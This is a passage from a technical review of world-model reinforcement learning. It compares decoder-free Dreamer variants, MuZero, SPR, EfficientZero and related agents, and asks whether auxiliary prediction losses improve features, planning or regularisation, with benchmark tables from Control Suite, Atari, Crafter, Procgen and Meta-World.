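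Another complaint is that reconstruction wastes capacity on irrelevant details. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) replaced the plain backgrounds of 20 Control Suite tasks with videos of driving cars. Their reimplementation of DreamerV3 averaged 84 points, compared with 48 for random play and a published average of 740 on the plain backgrounds. Its reconstructed images kept details of the traffic but lost the robot's body. On six of the tasks, Burchi and Timofte also tried multiplying the reward loss by 100 to draw more task-relevant information into the latent state. DreamerV3 still averaged only 101, against 661 for MuDreamer, which learns without reconstruction.

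Moving traffic behind a robot is close to a worst case for a decoder. On ordinary tasks, the drawback is longer training. Morihira and colleagues needed 7.0 hours to train their version of Dreamer for a million steps on a walking task, and 4.4 hours without the decoder.

### What can replace the decoder

Deleting the decoder without replacing it does not work, as the blocked gradients show. Something else has to keep information in the latent state, and five variants of Dreamer do this in different ways.

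| Agent | What replaces reconstruction | Result against the Dreamer version that reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| DreamingV2 | Matching a predicted latent state to the right image in a batch | Higher in 11 of 15 control tasks, lower in 4 |
| MuDreamer | Predicting the value and the previous action | Control Suite mean 785 against 740; Crafter 7.3% against 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | Predicting the encoding of the next observation | Crafter 16.2% against 14.5% |
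| R2-Dreamer | Matching the latent state to the encoding of the current observation | About equal on the Control Suite; much better with tiny objects |
| NE-Dreamer | Predicting the encoding of the next observation with a transformer | About equal on the Control Suite; much better on four memory tasks |

DreamingV2 uses a contrastive loss. The model predicts latent states up to three steps ahead, and each prediction has to fit its own image better than the other images in the batch. Okada and Taniguchi had to add a second contrastive loss before training made any progress, and they also used randomly shifted images and a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The gains were largest in robot-arm tasks, where DreamingV2 scored 327 against DreamerV2's 165 for lifting an object and 383 against 190 for opening a door. Reconstruction still worked better for a running cheetah and a walking figure seen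 from the side, where the robot fills much of the image. Scores varied a great deal between runs, so the count of 11 wins in 15 is only a rough measure of the difference.

R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer both borrow a loss called Barlow Twins from image recognition. For R2-Dreamer, Morihira and colleagues project the latent state into the same space as the encoder's description of the current image, and compute the correlation $C_{ij}$, across a batch, between feature $i$ of the projection and feature $j$ of the description. The loss is

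$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

with $\alpha=0.0005$. The first sum is small if each feature of the latent state tracks its counterpart. The second is small if different features carry different information. Suppose the encoder gives every image the same vector. A constant correlates with nothing, so every $C_{ii}$ is 0 and each feature adds 1 to the loss. SPR's cosine loss would give the same empty encoding a perfect score.

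This loss removed the need for shifted or otherwise altered images. DreamerPro, an earlier decoder-free variant, depends on such images, and without them its score fell almost to that of a Dreamer whose decoder was removed and not replaced. Adding random shifts to R2-Dreamer helped only marginally on the standard Control Suite and clearly hurt performance when the objects that mattered for the task were tiny.

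R2-Dreamer's latent state still has to account for the current image, but by matching its encoding instead of reconstructing its pixels. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough when the agent has to remember what it can no longer see. Their NE-Dreamer uses a small transformer to predict the encoding of the next image from the history of latent states and actions. They tested it on four tasks in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, where the agent has to navigate rooms and remember what they contain. After 50 million steps, it clearly outperformed DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on all four. Almost all of this advantage disappeared when they made it match the current encoding instead of the next one, and removing the transformer hurt performance similarly.

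That ablation is the best evidence in this group that looking ahead matters, and it agrees with SPR, which also did better when it predicted future screens than when it matched views of the same one. The comparison with DreamerV3 is less conclusive. Bredis and colleagues gave every world-model agent 12 million parameters, whereas Hafner and colleagues used 200 million for DeepMind Lab and found that DreamerV3 improves steadily with size. The four tasks also don't require fine visual detail, and Bredis and colleagues leave open whether prediction can match reconstruction on tasks that do.

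Dreamer-CDP is simpler. A small network predicts the next encoding from the memory $h_t$, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual encodings, as in SPR. To avoid collapse, Hauri and Zenke use a stop-gradient and give the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder. The higher rate keeps the predictor close to optimal, which is the condition Tang and colleagues needed for their theorem.

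Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% over seven runs in Crafter, a simplified imitation of Minecraft that scores an agent by the range of things it learns to do. The published score for DreamerV3 is 14.5%, and the difference could be chance ($p=0.10$). Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward, 9.8 against 11.7, so calling the two "on par" is fair for the Crafter score but generous for the reward.

In the ablations, the Crafter score dropped to 3.2% without the new prediction loss and to 6.3% without the dynamics and representation losses. Blocking the reward gradients reduced the score much less, to 12.7%. As in DreamerV2, most of the learning signal for the latent state came from the observations, but this time the model didn't have to reconstruct their pixels.

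Dreamer can stop reconstructing its observations on the tasks that these groups chose, but none of them has shown that a single replacement works across a range of tasks as broad as DreamerV3's 150. Most of the replacements match Dreamer on the Control Suite, where scores are already close to the maximum and leave little room for differences. MuDreamer matched DreamerV3 there and on Atari 100k, where its mean was 126% against 112% and its median 43% against 49%, but Hauri and Zenke measured it at half of DreamerV3's score in Crafter.

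### Are reward and value enough?

None of the five replacements relies on reward and value alone. Four of them tie the latent state to an image or its encoding. The fifth, MuDreamer, comes closest to using only reward and value. It takes its value prediction from MuZero, but it is also trained to predict the agent's last action from the latent state before that action and the encoding of the image after it.

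The extra task of predicting the agent's last action favours information about whatever the agent's actions change. If the agent can switch a lamp, comparing the lamp's colours before and after shows whether it pressed the switch. A lamp that alternates on its own gives no clue to the last action, so the loss does not require the model to represent it. This may be why MuDreamer kept the robot's body and blurred the traffic. On plain backgrounds, though, a decoder that could read MuDreamer's latent states without changing them easily reconstructed the whole scene, so even this model kept more information than it needed to predict rewards.

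Burchi and Timofte removed the value and action predictions separately and together, which is the closest thing to a direct test. All the agents below also have the dynamics and representation losses. The scores are for the 20 Control Suite tasks after a million steps.

| Other signals that train the latent state | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and continuation | 505 | 493 |
| Reward, continuation and previous action | 629 | 746 |
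| Reward, continuation and value | 648 | 811 |
| Reward, continuation, value and previous action (MuDreamer) | 785 | 850 |
| Reward, continuation and reconstruction (DreamerV3, published scores) | 740 | 809 |

With reward and value, the agent equalled DreamerV3's median but fell 92 points short of its mean. The two signals were therefore enough for a typical task in this suite, but clearly not for some others. Burchi and Timofte found that predicting actions helped considerably where rewards are sparse, as in the hopping task and the sparse-reward version of swinging a pole upright. MuZero also struggles when rewards are sparse. Adding the value raised the mean by 143 points over reward alone, which confirms that the value, which DreamerV2's ablation left out, is important.

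These failures don't count against value equivalence itself. Grimm and colleagues showed which models are good enough for planning, but did not claim that a network would find one from a million steps of reward and value. The failures also partly reflect Dreamer's design. MuZero trains its predictions of reward, value and policy on latent states up to five steps ahead, whereas Dreamer trains its reward and value heads on recorded play, using latent states that the encoder has just updated with the current image.

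On Atari, MuZero Reanalyze reached its median of 731% without any image loss. With the same 200 million frames, DreamerV2 reached 4% when only rewards, episode endings and the divergence trained its latent state. The two agents differ in many other ways, including computing time, which Hafner and colleagues put at 80 accelerator-days for MuZero and 10 for DreamerV2. Still, MuZero's result shows that a latent state learned without an image loss can support strong play if values and policies train it too.

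The decoder-free variants are therefore much stronger evidence that Dreamer can do without pixel reconstruction than that value equivalence is enough. Each performed well after its designers found another way to make the latent state carry information that the rewards had not supplied.

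## Do the extra losses enrich the model or only regularise the network?

An agent trained with an extra loss may play better for reasons that have little to do with a richer model. The loss also changes how fast the encoder learns and how closely the network can fit a small set of recorded games. Either effect could raise the score even if the agent never used a prediction to choose a move.

### Three explanations

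The extra loss may improve planning by teaching the model more about what will happen, so that a search or imagined practice leads to better decisions. It could also improve the features by helping the encoder learn sooner to tell apart the situations that matter, which would help every network that reads the latent state, whether or not the agent plans.

The remaining possibility is that the extra losses help by making memorisation harder. A network with millions of weights can memorise coincidences in two hours of play, such as a pattern of pixels that happened to come before a point. A second task leaves it less freedom to do that, an effect called regularisation.

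| Explanation | Agents that never plan | Abundant data | Arbitrary prediction targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better planning | No gain | Gain lasts while rewards leave gaps in the model | Little gain, since the planner has no use for them |
| Better features | Gain | Faster learning, with final scores equal or better | Gain if the predictions require the encoder to separate states that matter |
| Restraint | Gain | No gain, or harm | Gain from almost any target |

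If the extra losses only restrain the network, they should also help oversized networks most. They should be of little use on their own, because there would be no reward-based training of the encoder to restrain.

The explanations are compatible, but they are easy to confuse because many papers use "regularisation" for preventing representational collapse as well as overfitting. Collapse is a problem with the quality of the features.

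### Gains without a planner

SPR never plans, yet it still played better when Schwarzer and colleagues added their self-prediction loss, so better planning can't explain all of the benefit of the extra losses. EfficientZero, which does plan, gained even more from its consistency loss. The larger gain might reflect better search, but the two agents differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

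An older paper, *Loss is its own Reward* (2016), separates the effect of learned features from that of regularisation more cleanly. Its agents trained first on self-supervised tasks, whose targets come from the recorded data itself, and only then on rewards. The extra loss was absent in the second phase, so it could no longer regularise the network, but it could still help through the features already learned. These agents learned from less data than agents that started from random weights, and their final returns were about equal or better. Two improved ways of setting the initial weights helped much less. One had little effect, and the other helped in some cases and hurt in others.

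A good initialisation can make a network less prone to overfitting, so this doesn't entirely rule out regularisation. A stricter test would train the encoder only on the extra task.

### Predicting random features

Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, using targets not designed to be useful. Their agent was A2C, a model-free method that trains a policy and a value estimate together.

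To make the targets, they cut each 84 × 84 Atari screen into 16 patches and passed every patch through the same random linear function to get one number per patch. Each feature is how much a patch's number changes from one screen to the next. A random generator then combined features and actions into predictions up to eight actions deep. For example, one target could be the change in the top-left patch if the agent fires now, plus the change in another patch if it then moves left. With four available actions, the agent learns 528 such predictions.

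Zheng and colleagues used these random predictions in two ways. In the ordinary version, the prediction loss and the reward-based loss both trained the encoder. In the other, a stop-gradient prevented the reward-based loss from training the encoder, so the policy and value networks used features learned only from the random predictions.

The second version outperformed ordinary A2C across 49 Atari games and matched its final performance on 12 DeepMind Lab tasks. The predictions can't have helped by restraining reward-based training of the encoder, because there was none. Data wasn't especially scarce either, since the Breakout tests ran for 200 million frames, 500 times the Atari 100k limit. A2C is a weak baseline by later standards, but three hand-designed auxiliary tasks did not beat it on Atari under the same stop-gradient.

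A small experiment shows how predicting meaningless numbers can help. An agent moves at random in a walled room of 7 × 7 cells and has to learn the value of each cell, with a reward at one cell in the top row. The encoder learns only from predicting whether a move will hit a wall.

Predictions about a single move sort the cells into nine groups (the four corners, the four sides and the interior), while predictions about three moves identify every cell. For example, an agent starting in the third column hits the wall on its third step to the left, while one starting in the fourth can take three steps in either direction without hitting anything. Each of the seven columns therefore has its own pattern of bumps, and so does each row. At a depth of three moves, the learned values became as accurate as those of an agent trained on the reward in the usual way, although the bumps had no connection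 with the reward.

Random features also worked if there were enough of them. A single one did worse than the bumps, but 64 did equally well in the end.

Arbitrary targets can work, but not all do. On six Atari games, predicting only one step ahead did worst in every game, and predicting without the agent's actions was consistently worse than predicting with them. These differences would be hard to explain if the loss only regularised the network, but they make sense if predicting further ahead, under different actions, forces the encoder to separate more states.

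This bears on SPR and EfficientZero. The explanatory essay *EfficientZero*, published on the forum LessWrong, points out that SPR's target is initially a random projection of the future state, because the encoder that computes it starts with random weights. Early in training, the agent is therefore learning to predict random features of later screens, which Zheng and colleagues' results suggest is already useful. The analogy with fixed random functions of the screen weakens as training goes on, because SPR's targets change with the encoder and can collapse.

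### Some targets are better than others

If the gains come from features, then changing what the agent predicts should change the gains. Yue, Kang and colleagues, in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, started from SPR and asked its predicted latent states to be right about values as well. Their method, VCR, applies the agent's Q-value head both to the latent state that the model predicts and to the encoding of the screen that actually followed. For every action $a$, the first set of values has to match a target:

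$$\bar Q(a)=\begin{cases}\text{the } n\text{-step return} & \text{if the agent took action } a\\ Q(\text{encoded state},a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent has no search and doesn't use its predictions to act, so VCR tests whether value information improves the features, not whether it improves planning. All scores below are interquartile means on Atari 100k, as a percentage of the human reference.

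| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| DrQ (augmented screens, no prediction) | 28.0 |
| SPR | 33.7 |
| SPR with reward prediction | 35.4 |
| SPR, matching current value estimates for the action taken | 30.9 |
| SPR, matching current value estimates for all actions | 34.0 |
| **VCR** | **39.7** |

VCR's lead over SPR is about as large as SPR's lead over DrQ, but it depended on the target. When Yue and colleagues matched the predicted value of the chosen action to the agent's current estimate instead of the return, the score fell below plain SPR's. They suggest that the two losses then conflict, because Q-learning is moving that same estimate towards the return. This may also be why training predicted states on action values tended to make DeepMDP worse.

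They also checked whether VCR was simply training its value head on more examples. They replaced the value-matching loss with extra reward-based Q-learning, which amounts to using larger batches, and the score dropped to 27.2 in one version and 17.6 in another.

VCR still needs SPR's self-prediction loss, which Yue and colleagues kept to stabilise early training, when the value estimates are too inaccurate to be of much use in training the model. The result is close to EfficientZero's combination of self-prediction and value losses on predicted states, but without the search.

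*Loss is its own Reward* and VCR both use losses that people designed. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) instead selects losses by how well agents trained with them perform. Each candidate loss measures how well some of the encoded states, actions and rewards in a short stretch of play can be predicted from others. There are $7.5\times10^{20}$ possible losses. An evolutionary algorithm trained agents with 100 candidates at a time, kept the best quarter and varied them to make the next hundred. The search took 16,000 GPU hours for each of three simulated robot tasks.

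The winning loss predicts the encodings of two later states from one state and three actions. It also predicts two rewards. This is close to SPR, although the search began from a population that favoured dynamics and reward prediction. The winning loss also improved a Rainbow agent on Atari 100k, a setting not used in the search.

The results for all the losses tried are perhaps more informative than the best one alone. The table compares the average score of losses that include a given kind of prediction with the average of those that don't. An asterisk marks differences with $p<0.05$.

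| Prediction in the loss | Cheetah, images | Reacher, images | Walker, images | Cheetah, measurements | Hopper, measurements | Quadruped, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next latent state, from the current one and the action | +1 | +28* | +22 | +94* | +16* | −28 |
| Current latent state, from itself | +42* | +71* | +14 | −50* | −26* | −82* |
| Reward, from the state and the action | −31* | +38* | −8 | −33* | −11* | −114* |

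Predicting the next latent state helped in five of the six tasks. Predicting the current one helped only with images, where the agent sees a randomly cropped screen and has to learn to ignore the cropping. Reward prediction usually hurt, even though the winning loss included it. Losses with more states among their targets than among their inputs did better in all six tasks.

Regularisation alone does not explain this pattern. But the results are averages over an evolving population. Later candidates inherit several traits at once from successful parents, and each candidate was trained only once, so the significance asterisks probably overstate how certain the individual differences are.

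### Small networks benefit most

If the extra loss works by regularising an oversized network, it should matter less in a network with little spare capacity. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, found that it mattered more in such a network when they tested it in a small grid world.

Their agent sees an 8 × 8 arena from above and has to find a hidden reward from any starting cell. It learns by Q-learning, again without planning. They compared a version with no extra loss, one with only a loss that pushes apart the encodings of randomly chosen observations, and a full version that had this loss and also learned to predict the next latent state.

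With a large enough latent state, all three agents learned the task, and the predictive agent needed the fewest training steps. When Fang and Stachenfeld shrank the latent state, the predictive agent could still learn at sizes that were too small for the others. Varying the depth of the networks gave similar results.

Pushing encodings apart was not enough to produce this benefit. It spread the cells evenly through the latent space but did not preserve which cells were neighbours. The predictive agent's latent states more closely resembled a map of the arena. SPR's experiments with contrastive losses supported the same conclusion.

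Without an extra loss, more of the encoder's output units stayed silent throughout the task, and the encodings of different cells remained more alike. This mild form of representational collapse does most damage when the latent state is small, say ten numbers, because each silent unit is then a larger share of it.

When Fang and Stachenfeld also made the arena's transitions increasingly random, the advantage of prediction vanished. This fits the features explanation well, because an encoder can only learn structure from predictions if the transitions are predictable.

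The task is tiny, and the agents gathered their data by moving at random. Atari networks may be large enough that overfitting matters more than wasted units. Still, the experiment shows that the gain does not require an oversized network.

### Does the benefit disappear with enough data?

The best argument that the extra losses only regularise the network is that their benefit should shrink as training data grows. Readers who discussed the LessWrong essay on EfficientZero saw its consistency loss as an ordinary case of the bias-variance trade-off. An oversized network easily overfits 100,000 steps of play, and a second loss helps to prevent that. These readers expected a much smaller, possibly negative, effect at 200 million frames. At 20 billion, they expected the loss to make no difference to the final score or to lower it, compared with training on rewards alone.

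A simple estimate shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a state by averaging $n$ recorded returns, which scatter around the true value with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is $1/n$. Now suppose a second task pulls the estimate halfway towards a number that is wrong by 0.5. The pull halves the scatter but adds a constant error of 0.25, so the expected squared error becomes

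$$0.25^2+\frac{0.25}{n}$$

| Recorded returns | Error without the pull | Error with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.065 |

With four returns, the pull from the second task halves the error. With 100, the agent no longer needs the second task, and the same pull makes the error more than six times as large.

A self-prediction loss may not behave like this pull, because a network can often satisfy both sources at once, while the agent in the example can't. In the corridor, an encoder with room for both the cell and the lamp can predict the next latent state perfectly and still give every cell its correct value. Encoding the lamp then does no harm, however much data arrives. The loss should do harm only when capacity is too limited for both or the two training signals conflict. The argument is therefore a fairly good guide to the direction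 of the effect, but gives little indication of where the benefit should end or whether it should turn negative.

Ye and colleagues reported that the consistency loss sped up training even with more data, but they gave no scores for this and didn't say how much data they meant. Faster training also doesn't contradict the argument, because an agent can learn faster and still end up at the same score or a slightly lower one.

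Other experiments vary the amount of data more explicitly, and most of them find that the benefit shrinks as data increases. In *Loss is its own Reward*, the advantage of self-supervised pre-training was largest on small data budgets. VCR shows the same trend on six simulated robot tasks. After 100,000 steps, it averages 717, against 666 for SPR. After 500,000 steps, both average 886. Much of this convergence comes from the scoring scale, which is capped at 1,000, because four of the six tasks were nearly solved by then. The comparison also tests the value-matching loss that VCR adds to self-prediction, not self-prediction itself.

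These tasks provide little evidence that an agent with limited data needed self-prediction. DrQ, which only augments its screen images, averaged 695 points after 100,000 steps, slightly more than SPR.

CURL is the one clear case of a loss that turned harmful. This contrastive method, which matches different crops of the same stack of screens, had improved agents on Atari 100k, but it made A2C worse in Zheng and colleagues' much longer runs. They blame the loss itself because it doesn't involve predicting the future. That seems plausible, since the random predictions remained useful over the same long runs. But the earlier success came from a different agent, so nobody has shown CURL going from helpful to harmful within one experiment.

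Abundant data doesn't always make up for the lack of an extra loss, either. In the loss-search experiments, one task was to make a simulated humanoid stand, using measurements of its body instead of images. After a million steps, an agent trained with the winning loss from the image tasks scored 286 points, while one with the same encoder but no extra loss scored 7. An agent that falls over at once gets almost no information from rewards, and more of the same experience doesn't help much, so how informative the data is seems to matter at least as much as its quantity.

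*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) supports this point across many tasks with a more recent agent, REPPO, which learns a value function and a policy for simulated robots without planning. REPPO learns only from data its current policy has just collected. Its self-prediction loss trains the encoding of one state and action to predict the encoding of the next pair.

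Voelcker and colleagues removed this loss at two settings. In the default setting, the agent collects 131,072 transitions before each round of updates, and removing the loss made little difference on average. Removing it did more damage when the agent collected 32,768 transitions per round. We would expect this if the loss regularises the network, but also if better features matter more when each round brings less information. The experiment doesn't test the effect of the total amount of experience. Plain layer normalisation, which involves no prediction, also became more important at the smaller setting, so some of the benefit may come from stability.

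The average hides large differences between environments. The self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some and harmful in others. Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that it helps the value network retain information when rewards provide little, and interferes when rewards are already sufficient. They advise users to test the loss on their own task. Their conjecture would explain the humanoid result, and perhaps also why the consistency loss helped MuZero so much in Niu and colleagues' sparse-reward maze.

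### What is left, and the experiment that would test it

Better features explain the most evidence, including the gains in agents that never plan, the success of encoders trained only on random targets, and the advantage of the extra losses in small networks. Regularisation does not explain the last two. It probably still contributes on Atari 100k, where EfficientZero reuses each position many times, but its effect there would be hard to separate from that of better features, because the gain from either would shrink as data grows.

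Better planning can't explain SPR's gains, but nothing here rules out that it also helps EfficientZero. In Guei and colleagues' Breakout experiment, clearer predicted screens hardly improved play, but this is only weak evidence against better planning because those agents were also trained with a decoder.

None of these studies removes the consistency loss from a MuZero-style agent at several data budgets. That experiment would show whether the loss ever becomes harmful, but not why it helps. Finding out why would require applying the loss to one part of the agent at a time.

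Two variants of EfficientZero could test whether the consistency loss enriches the model or only regularises the network. In one, a stop-gradient would keep the loss from changing the encoder, so the loss would train only the dynamics function that the search uses. Any gain over an agent without the loss would then come from a better model. In the other, the loss would train the encoder through a second dynamics function that the search never uses, so any gain would come from better features, as it does in SPR.

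Running both variants with small and large networks, at 100,000, 1 million and 50 million steps, would also test the effect of regularisation. If regularisation is important, the second variant should gain most with the large network and the fewest steps, and predicting a fixed random projection of the next screen should help about as much as predicting the agent's own encoding of it.

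## Do richer models help when the levels or the reward change?

Atari agents are trained and tested on the same game with the same reward, so their scores can't show whether a model would still be useful if the levels or the reward changed. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) tests MuZero under two kinds of change. In procedural generalisation, the agent meets new layouts and colours, while the rules and the kind of reward stay the same. In task generalisation, the reward is new and the dynamics stay the same.

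Anand and colleagues found that self-prediction and reconstruction losses helped more when the levels changed than when the reward changed. This is surprising because MuZero's loss already trains the model on whatever determines the reward, and that hardly changes from one level to the next. A new reward can depend on something that never mattered before, like the lamp in the corridor, so one would expect the added losses to help most there.

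### New levels of the same game

Procgen is a set of 16 Atari-like games with computer-generated levels, so an agent can train on some levels and play others it has never seen. Anand and colleagues trained each agent on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames, on the harder of two difficulty settings. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is a game's nominal minimum and 1 its maximum.

They also tested parts of MuZero separately. Their Q-learning agent has MuZero's network design and replay of old games, but no tree search. A second version also learns a value-equivalent model over five steps, which trains its features but does not choose its moves. They then added one of three losses to the full MuZero agent: reconstruction, SPR's self-prediction or a contrastive loss on predicted latent states. The reconstruction loss adds the error of the worst pixel value to the average error, so the decoder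 can't do well by leaving out a small object. None of the three losses used augmented images.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning with that model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 |
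| MuZero with SPR | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The best earlier method scored 0.485 on new levels after 200 million frames. MuZero with the contrastive loss scored as well after 10 million frames as MuZero without it did after 30 million.

Learning a model raised the Q-learning agent's score by 0.09 even though the agent never planned with it. Moving to MuZero, which does plan, added another 0.05. Reconstruction added about as much to the agent without a planner (0.09) as to MuZero (0.07), which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from better features. The order of the three losses is less certain because these scores are medians of only three to five runs, and MuZero's individual runs with reconstruction ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

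The averages also mix two effects, since SPR can help the agent both learn its training levels and carry what it learned over to new ones. In Chaser and Plunder, plain MuZero played badly even on its training levels, so SPR mostly helped the agent learn the game. It raised scores on new levels from 0.24 to 0.89 in Chaser and from 0.17 to 0.91 in Plunder, and these two games account for nearly two-thirds of its average gain. In Jumper, MuZero had learned its training levels fairly well (0.75) but scored only 0.32 on new ones. SPR raised these scores to 0.90 and 0.73, so the agent carried over much more of what it had learned. In Dodgeball, however, SPR lowered the score on new levels from 0.77 to 0.41.

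Anand and colleagues fitted a decoder to plain MuZero to see what its latent states contained, using a stop-gradient so that the decoder could not influence the agent. In Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's exact position only from the latent state of the current frame. When the agent was trained with reconstruction, its latent states still contained the position several predicted steps later. Anand and colleagues conclude that in varied environments, rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the dynamics that matter for the task.

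The scores only partly support this. In Climber, reconstruction raised the score on new levels from 0.42 to 0.76. In Chaser, the score stayed at 0.24 despite the clearer predictions, while the two losses that don't reconstruct images reached 0.89.

On new levels of Fruitbot, MuZero scored only 0.31, while the Q-learning agent scored 0.69. Adding reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Anand and colleagues attribute such low scores to planning with an inaccurate model, whose errors add up over several steps.

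### Ten levels or an unlimited number

Anand and colleagues then varied the number of training levels while keeping the number of frames fixed. Each cell gives the score on the training levels, followed by the score on new ones.

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.09 |
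| 100 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.82 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

The extra losses seem to do more than keep the network from memorising levels, because they helped least with ten training levels, where memorising is easiest. They added 0.02 to 0.06 to the score on new levels with ten training levels, 0.11 to 0.18 with 100, and 0.12 to 0.25 with an unlimited supply. In the unlimited case, plain MuZero already does almost as well on new levels as on training levels, yet all three losses still improved its score.

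Better features explain this more easily. A network trained on ten levels can predict the next frame by recognising which level it is in. One trained on hundreds has to learn what the levels share, such as how enemies move and which walls block the way, and that knowledge also applies to levels it hasn't seen.

Regularisation may still account for part of the gain. When Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal training scores, those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels, as expected from a regulariser. MuZero also trains heavily on stored play, so it can overfit that data however many levels there are. Anand and colleagues ran each agent only once with 10 training levels, once with 100, and once or twice with unlimited levels. With ten training levels, all four agents did so badly on new levels that there was little room for differences to appear. The results make it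 unlikely that regularisation explains the whole gain, but they don't measure how much it contributes.

### New rewards for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues tested task generalisation on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. Agents train on ten tasks in the ML-10 benchmark and on 45 in ML-45, and are then tested on tasks they have not practised. The agents learned from images for 50 million frames. "Zero-shot" in the table means success on the new tasks before any training on them, and "fine-tuned" means success after another 10 million frames of practice.

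| Benchmark and test | Q-learning | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 78.1% | 82.5% |
| ML-10, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| ML-10, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
| ML-45, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
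| ML-45, fine-tuned | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on the new tasks. Adding reconstruction made almost no difference to zero-shot success, while adding the contrastive loss or SPR lowered it. The agents trained with those two losses had also learned the training tasks less well, so poor transfer does not explain the whole drop.

After fine-tuning, the success rate was 3.4 percentage points higher with reconstruction on ML-10 and 5.0 points higher on ML-45. Anand and colleagues still report no benefit because they judged fine-tuning by cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall in success over all 10 million frames. An agent can finish with slightly higher success than another and still have as much regret if it didn't improve faster. With two or three runs per agent, a final difference of a few points is also weak evidence.

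They suggest four reasons why so little transferred:

- The agent gathered its data while pursuing the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate in the situations that other tasks involve.
- Training on task rewards may lead the model to over-represent whatever those tasks needed. Value-equivalent models may therefore be a poor basis for new rewards.
- Even an agent that knows the dynamics still has to find out what the new reward is, and exploring for it may be the real bottleneck.
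- The agent sees only the last 15 frames, which may be too little to work out which task it faces.

If over-specialised features were the main obstacle, reconstruction should have helped noticeably, because it makes the latent state account for the whole image, but it didn't. Reconstruction can't supply experience that the agent never gathered or information about the new reward, so those two explanations look stronger.

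Meta-World also changes more than the reward. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* that the ML-10 test tasks contain objects the agent never saw in training. Part of the failure may therefore come from unfamiliar dynamics.

For both reasons, the low zero-shot scores are weak evidence of whether MuZero's model can be used to plan for rewards it was not trained on. A fair test would keep the objects the same and give the agent the new reward function.

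### Exploring before the reward is known

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) comes close to that test. Its method, Plan2Explore, uses the first Dreamer's world model, including the reconstruction loss, and works in two phases.

1. The agent explores without any task reward. Five small networks, trained alongside the model, each predict the encoding of the next image. The variance of their predictions serves as the exploration reward. A policy trained in imagination then steers the agent towards places where it expects the five to disagree.
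2. The experimenters supply a reward function and use it to label the stored images. The agent learns to predict this reward from its latent states, and trains a new policy inside the model without any further play.

Disagreement is a better guide than prediction error when the environment involves chance. If a lamp changes colour at random, all five networks learn to predict the average, so the variance between their predictions drops to zero and the agent stops seeking out the lamp. The prediction error never drops to zero, so an agent that seeks out prediction error could watch the lamp forever.

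On 20 simulated control tasks with image observations, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout, and it beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop. So a single model trained without knowledge of the task was good enough for learning several behaviours.

Another experiment shows how much this depended on the data. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tried to use its experience for three other rewards: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. This failed for all three, as the experience worked only about as well as data from random actions. Plan2Explore succeeded at all four tasks.

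Both agents learned by reconstructing images of the same body. The runner's model also learned from the running reward, but that seems to matter less than the difference in what the two agents had seen. A cheetah that only practises running forward provides few images of flips for the model to learn from. In this case, a rich loss was not enough to make the model general across goals.

Walker and colleagues studied exploration with a MuZero agent that also had SPR's self-prediction loss. They first replaced the task reward with the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. This error is large for unfamiliar observations. They then fine-tuned the agent on the task reward. Unlike Sekar and colleagues, they did not give the agent the reward function, so it had to discover the reward by playing.

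In Crafter, a small imitation of Minecraft, the agent explored for 150 million steps and then had 1 million steps with rewards. It scored 16.4%, compared with 4.4% without the exploration phase. DreamerV3's published score was 14.5% without such a phase, so a direct comparison doesn't account for the agent's much greater experience.

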